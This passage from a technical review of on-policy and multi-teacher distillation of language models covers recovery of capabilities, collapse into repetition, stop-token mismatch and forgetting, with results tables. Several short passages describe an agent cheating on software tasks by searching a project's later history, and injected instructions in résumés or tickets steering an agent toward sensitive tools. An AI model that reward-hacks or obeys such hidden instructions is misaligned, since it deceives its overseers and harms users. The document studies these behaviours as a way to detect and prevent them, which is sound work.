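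An earlier version of a model does not always succeed as a teacher. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*, tried to restore general capabilities in two Qwen3 models, one specialised in role-play and the other in medicine. They used two teachers at once. The original model graded answers to general prompts, and the specialised model graded answers in its own field to protect the new skill. The table shows IFEval scores.

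| Stage | Role-play model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| After specialised training | 67.7 | 49.0 |
| After off-policy distillation | 76.0 | 48.6 |
| After on-policy distillation | 79.7 | 48.1 |

On-policy distillation restored most of the role-play model's instruction following and did somewhat better than off-policy distillation. Neither method helped the medical model. Chen and colleagues found that the updates from the two teachers mostly opposed each other. They also note that their general prompts may not have covered everything the original model had trained on. Giving each teacher separate training steps and concentrating on the answers with the largest disagreements raised the role-play model's score slightly further, to 80.4. Thinking Machines avoided the conflict between teachers by using only the original model as teacher during its repair.

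## MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4: merging several teachers into one model

Chen and colleagues used two teachers to repair one model. In 2026, several developers used many specialised teachers, sometimes more than ten, to build their main models. Each teacher is better at one kind of task and is usually the same size as the student, whereas Qwen's small models learned from larger ones.

Developers train separate specialists because different skills need different rewards. A program can check a mathematical answer, code has to run in a test environment, and creative writing needs a judge. Training one model on every skill at once can improve one skill but make another worse, while training the skills one after another can weaken those learned earlier.

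### From specialists to one model

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method that the electronics company Xiaomi uses:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain.
2. Copy the result several times and train each copy by reinforcement learning in one domain. These specialists become the teachers and do not change again.
3. Take another copy from step 1 as the student.
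4. Draw a batch of prompts from all the domains and let the student answer them.
5. Send each answer to the specialist for that prompt's domain for grading.
6. Update the student to reduce the reverse KL from that specialist, then return to step 4.

The egg problem would go to the mathematics specialist, and a faulty program would go to the coding specialist. In several of these pipelines, the prompts come from the specialists' own training sets, which makes it easy to choose the teacher.

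Only one teacher grades each answer, so the computation needed for grading does not grow with the number of teachers, as the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) points out for a model with twelve. The teachers can also grade finished answers while the student is still writing others, and in Xiaomi's runs grading added almost no time. If one specialist teacher's training fails, developers can restart that training without disturbing the other teachers.

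### Four pipelines compared

Four reports describe versions of this method: Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Zhipu AI's *GLM-5* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The table shows what each developer reports about the distillation stage. An outcome reward is given for the result of the whole answer, such as a correct solution.

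| | MiMo-V2-Flash | GLM-5 | DeepSeek-V4 | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in training | Last | Last | Last, replacing reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | Middle, with four types of reinforcement learning still to come |
| Teachers | Specialists in six named areas and the student's starting version; no total given | Final models from earlier stages; no total given | More than ten | Three |
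| Teacher's scores | Sampled token | Sampled token | Full vocabulary | Sampled token |
| Outcome reward | Added by default | None | None | None |
| Specialist and merged scores | Given for 12 tests | Not given | Not given | Mathematics only: 92.0 on AIME'25, level with the teacher |

GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 use distillation largely to repair damage from earlier training. GLM-5 went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, and each stage could damage what the model had learned before. The final models from earlier stages then served as its teachers. Reinforcement learning had tended to shorten Nemotron-Cascade 2's reasoning, and its mathematics teacher was the version of the model from before any reinforcement learning. Of its other two teachers, one specialised in human preferences and the other in a mixture of instruction following, tool use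 and science questions.

DeepSeek chose full-vocabulary scoring because it considered the sampled-token form too noisy and often unstable. To save space, the program stores the teacher's last internal state for each token and recomputes the scores from it. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, that state is 7,168 numbers, compared with about 128,000 scores. The program also sorts the answers by teacher, so it needs only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time.

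More recent pipelines vary the method. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the training of MiMo-V2.5, the successor to MiMo-V2-Flash, still ends with distillation and an outcome reward. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses four teachers and forward KL over each teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one category. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses more than ten teachers over two rounds, training some second-round teachers from the first merged model.

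NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some test scores peaked within a few steps and then declined, while others were still rising. NVIDIA therefore trained the Super model in two stages, with 30 steps mainly on agent tasks and reasoning, which improved quickly, followed by 40 steps mainly on conversation and images. In both stages, a frozen copy of the student's starting version graded its responses to prompts that belonged to none of the active specialists. This limits how far the student drifts from its starting version.

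The second stage also softened the grades by replacing the teacher's probability with a mixture:

target = 0.2 · teacher's probability + 0.8 · student's probability

In the egg problem, this shrinks the penalty for writing 74 from −3.69 to −0.22, and the reward for writing 84 from +0.69 to +0.18. No penalty can fall below ln(0.8), or about −0.22, however low a probability the teacher assigns to the token.

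### How much of each specialist survives

The share of a specialist's score that the merged model keeps can be misleading. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, MiMo-V2-Flash kept 88% of its specialist's score, but the student had already reached 82% of it before distillation. A better measure is the share of the specialist's gain:

share kept = (merged − student before) / (specialist − student before)

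The table applies this to seven tests for which MiMo-V2-Flash had a separate specialist. IFBench tests whether a model can follow unusual instructions, and its figures come from Ma and colleagues. HMMT is a mathematics competition, SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, and τ²-Bench tests customer service with tools.

| Test | Student before | Specialist | Merged model | Share of gain kept |
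|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
| τ²-Bench | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| IFBench | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84% |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |

These figures do not show whether another way of combining the specialists would have worked as well. Ma and colleagues compared several methods on a smaller scale, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and three specialists, without an outcome reward. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned model. The table gives the share of each specialist's gain that the final model achieved.

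| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Adding up the specialists' changes to the weights | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
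| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

On-policy distillation had the best average and the most even results. Its lead over fine-tuning was largest in software engineering, where an agent may take up to 50 turns and has many chances to reach a situation the specialist's own runs do not cover. The mathematics column is less reliable because the specialist was only about nine points better than the student, so a single point is about 11% of the gap.

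Fine-tuning can also outperform on-policy distillation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student with specialists of either the same size or 8 billion parameters. With same-size specialists, all the methods recovered at least 96% of the specialists' performance on a set of agent tasks. With the larger ones, fine-tuning recovered 99.3% and on-policy distillation only 73.3%. But fine-tuning lowered the student's score on tasks outside the training domains by 14.8 points, compared with 3.3 for on-policy distillation. A developer who wants to add a skill without disturbing the rest of a model's behaviour may prefer on-policy distillation, even when it recovers less of the specialists' performance.

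### Why a shared origin makes grading easier

Specialists trained from the student's starting point share its vocabulary and assign similar probabilities to most tokens. The log-ratio is close to zero wherever reinforcement learning left the specialist unchanged, so the grades are concentrated on tokens where the specialist learned something. The student's prefixes also resemble text the specialist might have generated, so the specialist's next-token probabilities should be more reliable.

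Ma and colleagues tried replacing their mathematics specialist with a much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B. The starting reverse KL rose from about 0.04 to 0.19 per token, and the student got worse at mathematics during training even though the new teacher was stronger.

### Ending above or below a specialist

A merged model can beat its mathematics specialist because it also learns from the other specialists. Xiaomi found that reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved mathematics and general reasoning, so the coding specialist may have helped with both. MiMo-V2-Flash's outcome reward also still favours correct answers after the student has matched its teacher. However, some of the score differences are probably noise. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the merged model scored 1.7 points above its mathematics specialist on AIME'26 and 3.3 points below it on AIME'25.

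Xiaomi's report doesn't explain the low BrowseComp result. That specialist came from fine-tuning, whereas the others in the MiMo-V2-Flash table came from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning may have given the specialist search habits that the student almost never tried on its own, and reverse KL strengthens such habits slowly.

The merge can also change behaviour that no specialist was meant to improve. Arena-Hard uses a judge model to compare answers to open-ended requests. On its difficult prompts and creative writing parts, MiMo-V2-Flash's best teacher was the model's own starting version. After the merge, the model's score on difficult prompts still rose from 50.0 to 54.1, while its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

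An average across domains can hide a larger loss in one of them. In *P²-MOPD* (2026), small students started from a combination of their specialists' weights and then learned from those specialists by on-policy distillation. The students quickly recovered the specialists' ability in three domains but lagged in medicine. In all three runs at 1.7 billion parameters, the student finished with less of the medical specialist's ability than it had at the start.

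Teaching the domains in turn can cause forgetting. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites an experiment in which a student taught by three teachers one after another forgot much of what it had learned, unless the teachers planned in similar ways. Mixing the prompts avoids long periods without one of the teachers. A second round of distillation can recover some of what the first missed. Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from their merged model and distilled again, which raised the average share, measured against the original specialists, from 94% to 99%.

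### Whether a specialist's behaviour survives

In their results for this stage, none of the four developers compares a specialist's refusals, honesty or caution with the merged model's. Xiaomi trained a specialist in safety alignment, using a judge model to grade answers against written criteria, but none of the 12 tests it reports before and after distillation measures safety. GLM-5's general training rewarded fewer hallucinations and more empathetic replies. Its developers wanted the final stage to recover whatever had faded, but they give no figures for how much it recovered of these two behaviors. Yang and colleagues report that distillation raised Nemotron-Cascade 2's Arena-Hard scores, but those scores reflect both the quality of an answer and its manner, and the comparison omits the preference teacher's own score.

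Of the abilities scored in both the specialist and the merged model, instruction following is the closest to a disposition. On-policy distillation kept 95% of the specialist's gain in Ma and colleagues' experiment and 84% in MiMo-V2-Flash. But fine-tuning on the specialists' answers kept 101% in Ma and colleagues' experiment, so these scores give no reason to think that on-policy training passes on behaviour better than imitation does.

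Xiaomi did check for one kind of misbehaviour. Some software tasks accidentally included the project's later history, where a model could look up the correct repair instead of working it out. In a trial with another model, Xiaomi counted commands that searched this history. It then removed the later history from its own training tasks and reports that repeated checks found no such cheating in its model. It doesn't give separate rates for the specialist and the merged model. The check matters because a specialist that had learned to look up the answer would have given those commands a high probability, which would have trained the student to use them. MiMo-V2-Flash's outcome reward would have reinforced them too.

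Nemotron 3 Ultra includes a safety specialist that learned to resist instructions hidden in the documents an agent reads. In each training task, the user makes a harmless request, but a document such as a résumé or a support ticket contains an instruction to use a different, sensitive tool. The agent's tool use is recorded, so a developer could easily run the same attacks on the specialist and the merged model and compare how often each obeys.

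Sending each prompt to one specialist is a problem for dispositions such as caution, which, unlike mathematical skill, should apply to every kind of task. If a coding task contains a hidden instruction, the coding specialist grades the student's response, and reinforcement learning on code may have made that specialist less careful. The safety specialist grades only its own prompts, so its caution carries over to coding tasks only if the student generalises. A test of the merged model therefore needs to include attacks inside coding and research tasks, as well as the kinds of task the safety specialist trained on.

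## Teachers that grade badly: collapse and failed transfer

Ma and colleagues' student got worse at mathematics when they replaced its specialist teacher with a much larger and stronger one. In on-policy distillation, the teacher judges prefixes it would seldom have written, and it can judge them badly even if it solves problems well. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) propose two conditions for a teacher to help. It should reason in a similar way to the student, and it should have abilities that the student's training did not cover.

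### Similar reasoning and new abilities

To test the condition about reasoning, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that were about equally good at mathematics. The first was the finished Qwen3-4B. The second was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which they expected to reason more like a base model. The student learned more from the second teacher. They measured similarity by overlap, the share of tokens that appear in both models' lists of most likely next tokens. Overlap started higher with the second teacher and later evened out between the two runs, but the difference in test scores remained. The training prompts also favoured the second teacher, because they came from the set used for its reinforcement learning.

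The student for the condition about new abilities was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. It learned little from R1-Distill-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe, but much more from that 7B model after further reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 student showed the same pattern with a teacher before and after reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues then reversed the process by using a model's earlier version as its teacher. The student was JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning. With R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher, it lost almost everything that reinforcement learning had added. It fell to about the same level with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student had moved towards the way these teachers write without gaining the larger one's accuracy. Developers who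 use an earlier version of a model to restore lost behaviour therefore risk undoing later training.

A teacher's new abilities might consist only of answers to more of the training problems. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* with one set of 7,000 problems that both of a student's teachers had solved and another that neither had solved. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in average accuracy over six mathematics tests.

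| Student | Teacher | Both teachers solved the problems | Neither teacher solved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The good teachers helped just as much on problems the teachers themselves had got wrong, so the student must have been learning something more general about how to reason. Yang, Tang and colleagues propose that this includes where the teacher is uncertain, since high entropy often marks a point where several lines of reasoning are open. To test this separately, they trained R1-Distill-1.5B with a copy of itself as the teacher. Such a copy would normally teach it nothing, but they adjusted the copy's temperature at every token until its entropy matched JustRL-1.5B's. This kept the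 copy's ranking of tokens the same as the student's at the start. The student still gained 2.2 points after 100 steps, compared with 4.8 when JustRL-1.5B itself was the teacher.

Their results also qualify the condition that the student and teacher should reason similarly. Across ten pairs of models, students gained more when their pattern of uncertainty initially differed more from the teacher's. The Qwen3 student also tended to gain more when its initial overlap with the teacher was lower. All ten teachers were closely related to their students, so similarity may help only up to a point, after which the student has little left to learn from the teacher.

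### What changes at each token

In a successful run with JustRL-1.5B as teacher, overlap rose from 72% to 91%. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability throughout. Li and colleagues found that training on the shared tokens alone worked almost as well as training on the student's 16 most likely tokens, while training on the unshared ones worked much less well. On-policy distillation therefore mostly moves probability between tokens that both models already consider likely.

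With R1-Distill-7B as teacher, overlap barely changed. Yet this teacher's average score for a whole answer was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 75% of the time, about the same as JustRL-1.5B's 73%. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's token-level grades may conflict and partly cancel out, but they did not test this.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found a similar limit for whole answers. They sampled 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems from R1-Distill-1.5B before and after distillation. For problems that only the trained student had solved, they sampled 768 more answers from the untrained student and checked solutions by hand. They found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The search was one-sided because the trained student got no extra attempts, but the result still weakens the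 Qwen team's suggestion that distillation lets a student solve new problems.

### A student that learned to repeat itself

Cui and colleagues compared a run that worked with one that collapsed. Both used sampled-token reverse KL for 100 rounds of 256 answers. In the run that worked, JustRL-1.5B taught R1-Distill-1.5B. In the run that collapsed, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The table gives results on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

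| | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

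The student taught by JustRL-1.5B gained 16.2 points and came to resemble its teacher. The student taught by Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points, but nearly all its answers reached the length limit, and more than a third were badly repetitive. Qwen3-4B itself had neither problem. The failure wasn't visible in the training loss, which settled as smoothly as in the successful run.

Cui and colleagues then tested whether the failed student had taken up its teacher's preferences. They collected answers that each student had written before training and ranked them by the teacher's average log-ratio, the per-token reward from MiniLLM. They measured how far training had moved the student's log-probabilities in favour of the top tenth of answers over the bottom tenth. The shift was 0.07 in the successful run and about 26 in the failed one, so the failed student had learned its teacher's ranking much more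 strongly.

The failure came from how the teacher ranked answers. Before any training, JustRL-1.5B gave its highest scores to answers that were shorter and more often correct, while Qwen3-4B favored answers that were long, cut off, repetitive and almost always wrong. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a phrase has appeared several times, both models give its next appearance a probability close to 1, even though the teacher wouldn't have started the loop. The log-ratio is then close to zero, which is a good score because the average reward at a prefix can never be positive. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens with an average reward of −0.2. If the student then repeats itself for 7,500 more tokens at a reward of about zero, the average rises to about −0.01.

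The same could happen with a disposition such as caution. A cautious teacher may give a high probability to the next step of a reckless plan, even if the teacher would never have proposed that plan. A student could then match the teacher's grades closely and still end up less cautious. Developers therefore need to compare what the two models do when each writes its own answers.

### Different ways to stop

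Some of the collapse may have a simpler cause. A model ends an answer by writing a stop token. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mostly uses one that marks the end of a document, while the teacher, Qwen3-4B, mostly uses one that marks the end of a turn in a conversation. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this same pair in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*. When the student stops, the teacher gives its stop token a low probability, even where the teacher would have stopped too, so training penalises the student for stopping. The student can't easily switch to the teacher's token because it gives that token a probability of about 1 in 100 billion, so it practically never writes it. At the ends of answers, the student's probability for its own stop token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero, and answers grew until they hit the length limit.

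Letting either token end an answer changed almost nothing, because the grades stayed the same. When Yang, Yu and colleagues instead graded both tokens as a single "stop" action, the answers stayed much closer to the teacher's length. The same change greatly reduced the problem in pairs of Llama and Gemma models. Another model, K2-Horizon, still produced longer answers later on, and the researchers do not explain why.

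An answer that runs into the length limit contains no stop token, so the penalty doesn't apply. This may partly explain why Qwen3-4B scored such answers so highly in Cui and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3-4B was also the less helpful teacher in Li and colleagues' test of similar reasoning, so some of the harm they attribute to different reasoning may come from different stop tokens.

### Starting from the teacher's text

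Li and colleagues' main remedy is to start with off-policy training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers written by Qwen3-4B, then distilled on-policy with about 30,000 other prompts. This student had higher overlap with the teacher from the start and stayed ahead of one that went straight to on-policy distillation with the same prompts. It had also seen 200,000 more examples, so a better match with the teacher may not explain all of its lead.

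Cui and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned model, and it never fell into repetition. As another remedy, they left the student's starting point unchanged and ignored every answer that reached the length limit. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

| Training with Qwen3-4B as teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model before distillation | 1.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 10.2% |
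| The same, ignoring cut-off answers | 13.2% |
| On-policy distillation after fine-tuning on teacher text | 16.4% |

A student that learned only from answers that weren't cut off did better than one that learned from all answers, even though those were only about a tenth of the total. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, ignoring cut-off answers added only half a point.

Fine-tuning may prevent the collapse both by teaching the student to stop as the teacher does and by making loops rarer. The first explanation has some support. When Yang, Yu and colleagues started from versions of K2-Horizon that already gave the teacher's stop token a substantial probability, ordinary on-policy distillation did not make the answers run on.

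The other remedy is to use prompts that resemble those in the teacher's training. Li and colleagues kept the mathematics problems the same but worded the instructions as they were in JustRL-1.5B's training, and the student improved on all three tests. Using problems that a teacher had trained on also helped, but made the student's output much less varied. Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other prompts to limit this.

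### The same teacher in both stages

If a student begins with fine-tuning, developers choose a teacher twice, once to write the examples and once to grade. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, found that the same model should do both. They tested the combinations of these choices on two students and measured accuracy on AIME'24.

| Student | Author of the fine-tuning text | Graded by the same model | Graded by another model |
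|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B | 65.4% | 62.4% (QwQ-32B) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | QwQ-32B | 62.8% | 61.2% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-32B | 68.5% | 64.8% (QwQ-32B) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 65.0% (Qwen3-32B) |

Changing teachers lowered scores by 1.5 to 3.7 points. These scores are the evidence that a mismatch does harm, because Wu and colleagues' proof only limits how far a mismatch can shift the training updates. The harm is usually moderate. Thinking Machines' student still gained ten points with text from QwQ-32B and grades from a Qwen3 model.

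The mismatch lowered scores by as much as 6.8 points in Wu and colleagues' lower-compute method, in which the teacher grades one fixed batch of the student's answers before training begins. A student that writes new answers throughout training can partly recover from the mismatch.

A follow-up paper, *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026), traced part of the problem to style. A student fine-tuned on Qwen3-8B's text averaged 48.3% on three mathematics tests. Training it with the fixed-batch method, with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking as the grader, raised the average only to 48.6%. Many of the largest disagreements between the two models occurred at phrases such as "But let me check" and "Alternatively", which are weak evidence of whether the reasoning is right.

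To remove this effect, Wu and colleagues estimated how much of each grade was routine and subtracted that amount. Their estimate was the mean of two averages: the teacher's disagreement with the student about the same token in other answers, and its disagreement about tokens at a similar stage that were equally surprising to the student. The student's average score rose to 51.7%, still below the 55.4% that the same student had reached with the smaller but matching Qwen3-8B as grader, although the test settings differed slightly.

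This correction could backfire when the student is meant to learn a disposition. A teacher that habitually hedges or adds warnings does so in much the same words from answer to answer, so the method would treat the habit as style and remove at least part of it from the grades.

### Which corrections help

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, asked which of a teacher's corrections are worth learning. Without changing the student's weights, they had the teacher replace individual tokens as the student generated text. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two models' most likely next tokens differed at about 14% of positions.

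On problems that the teacher always solved and the student had never solved, one replacement raised the success rate only from 9.9% to 11.3%. Many replacements helped more. On 200 randomly chosen problems, the student alone was right 28.4% of the time. About 23 replacements per answer, at randomly chosen disagreements, raised this to 36.1%. About 103 raised it to 52.0%, and about 408 to 74.5%, close to the teacher's own 76.9%.

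When the teacher replaced the student's tokens only where it gave them a very low probability, or where the KL divergence was large, about 25 replacements achieved roughly as much as 100 random ones. Replacements at words such as "wait" and "but", which often mark a change of direction, were not significantly better than random ones.

Li, Hou and colleagues then trained the student by on-policy distillation. It adopted the teacher's first choice at 35.5% of the original disagreements, while new disagreements appeared elsewhere. The rate was only 14.6% where the teacher's choice was outside the student's 16 most likely tokens. Yet a single replacement at these positions had raised the success rate by 5.3 points on average, more than at the other disagreements. Their training compared the two models only on the student's top 16 tokens, so it did not directly raise the probability of a teacher's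 choice outside that set. The opening words of a refusal could also fall outside it if the student always complies.

In some runs, agreement also rose while accuracy stalled or fell. In several of these, the student kept the teacher's first choice but gave it a lower probability, so it wrote that choice less often.

The quality of a teacher's grades also depends on whether the student's answer is correct. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates from teachers' grades with an ideal update. The updates were much closer to the ideal on incorrect answers than on correct ones, where the grades tended to be noisy.

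### Grades late in long answers

Grades also become less useful as an answer goes on. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried six limits on answer length when training R1-Distill-1.5B. Limits of about 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, training became unstable in its later steps. In the 15,000-token run, the student's entropy first rose at the ends of answers, and the increase then spread towards the beginning.

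They also took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them at various points and let the teacher finish. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. DAgger's guarantee depends on the teacher being able to recover from the student's mistakes, and by then it hardly could. The student had probably gone badly wrong in these unusually long answers, so the teacher's advantage may shrink more slowly in ordinary ones.

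*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found the same decline with a 32-billion-parameter teacher. That teacher stayed much more confident when it continued its own text, so length alone does not explain the decline. *ADWIN* (2026) reports that a teacher's probabilities spread over more tokens later in a student's answer, and *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) reports that the gap between the teacher's first and second choices shrinks. According to *Less is More* (2026), late grades increasingly reflect how the teacher would continue the student's existing path rather than the teacher's assessment of the original problem.

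The evidence is less clear for shorter answers. Li, Hou and colleagues, whose student wrote at most about 3,000 tokens before training, also found that later prefixes were harder to rescue, but the benefit of replacing a single token did not consistently depend on its position.

Several methods respond by grading only the early part of each answer. That may suit mathematics, where an early mistake often decides the result. It works less well for teaching caution to an agent that carries out long tasks, because the chance to delete a file or send a message it shouldn't may come only near the end. Grading only the early text leaves that behavior ungraded, but grading the late text relies on a teacher reading thousands of tokens it would not have written.

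## A controlled comparison of student-written and teacher-written text

On-policy training takes more compute and time than reusing a teacher's text, because the student has to keep writing new answers. In one comparison, from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), it took about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Researchers have claimed that a model trained on its own text forgets less of what it could already do, changes fewer of its parameters, and performs better on tasks unlike those it trained on. These benefits might justify the extra compute and time.

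### The case for the student's own text

Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured how accuracy changed on the others, including two safety tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the fine-tuning text. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

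| Task trained on | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss on other tasks | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in other ways, so the researchers removed some of those differences. Forgetting stayed low in most cases without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and fairly low with a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare each answer's reward with those of other answers. Fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of answers at the start of each pass through the data. The researchers concluded that on-policy text was the main reason forgetting stayed low.

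Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern in dozens of runs with different training settings. They argue that a task usually has many good solutions. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, whereas fine-tuning pulls the model towards whatever solution the examples contain. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. However, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that this relationship did not always hold in their own experiments.

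In the image experiment, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also worked out which correct labels would move the model least. Fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which showed that on-policy text is not essential for limiting forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal also cast doubt on an earlier finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged. In their own runs, they traced the unchanged parameters to a 16-bit number format, which rounds very small updates away. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well and almost every parameter changed.

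Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with a teacher that was a copy of the student but could see a worked example for each question. On science questions, the on-policy student scored 70.2%, compared with 66.2% after fine-tuning on the examples. Its average on six older tests fell from 65.5% to 64.5%, while fine-tuning reduced it to 53.4%. In another experiment, the models learned about recent natural disasters and then answered questions that relied indirectly on those facts. The on-policy student answered 98% correctly, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned one.

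However, the researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, and the learning rates they tried differed by up to a factor of ten. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights. If fine-tuning needed a higher rate to do well on the new task, that higher rate could have caused some of the forgetting.

### Changing one thing at a time

Piskorz and colleagues independently varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the KL direction and the learning rate. In their main experiments, Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters taught students with 1 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three numbers to reach a target. The researchers first trained a separate teacher for each task so that it had something to teach. Each student then trained for 150 steps with full-vocabulary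 supervision, at a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00005. The researchers ran every combination with three random seeds.

The best average accuracy over the three tasks was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The KL direction mattered more than the source of the text. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% across both text sources and both learning rates, while reverse KL gave 35% to 72%.

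Forgetting and the number of changed parameters depended mainly on the learning rate. To measure forgetting, Piskorz and colleagues averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, programming, instruction following, emotional understanding, truthfulness, social bias and toxic language. They counted a parameter as unchanged if it had moved by less than one millionth. Each range in the table covers both text sources and both KL directions.

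| | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average score on the seven tests | At most 1.3 points | Loss of 11.2 to 14.0 points |
| Parameters left unchanged | 85.3% to 89.6% | 51.9% to 60.0% |

In tests of more learning rates on Countdown, students trained on teacher-written text forgot slightly less than those trained on student-written text at almost every rate. Repeating the experiment with Qwen models also showed no consistent benefit from student-written text. At the higher learning rate, text that favoured the student's own choices increased forgetting under forward KL.

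At the higher rate, the students scored much worse on knowledge, programming, instruction following and emotional understanding, but most improved slightly on truthfulness and social bias. None of the seven tests measured whether a student refuses harmful requests.

The learning rate may explain part of the earlier results. When Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own earlier answers, they used a default rate of 0.0001, twice the higher rate that Piskorz and colleagues used. A rate of 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the model improved less on the new task, even with more training. Among the models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared, the median published rate was ten times higher for the fine-tuned models than for those trained by reinforcement learning or on preferences, according to Piskorz and colleagues.

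Learning rates can't be the whole explanation, since *RL's Razor* compared the methods over many settings. Another reason may be that distillation leaves the student less freedom. A reward for correct answers lets a model settle on whichever solution is closest to its existing behaviour, but a teacher's probabilities specify one solution. A student that learns to match them therefore ends up behaving much the same way whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. If so, the benefit that *RL's Razor* found may depend on a reward that many different answers can satisfy.

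### Why reverse KL depends more on the author

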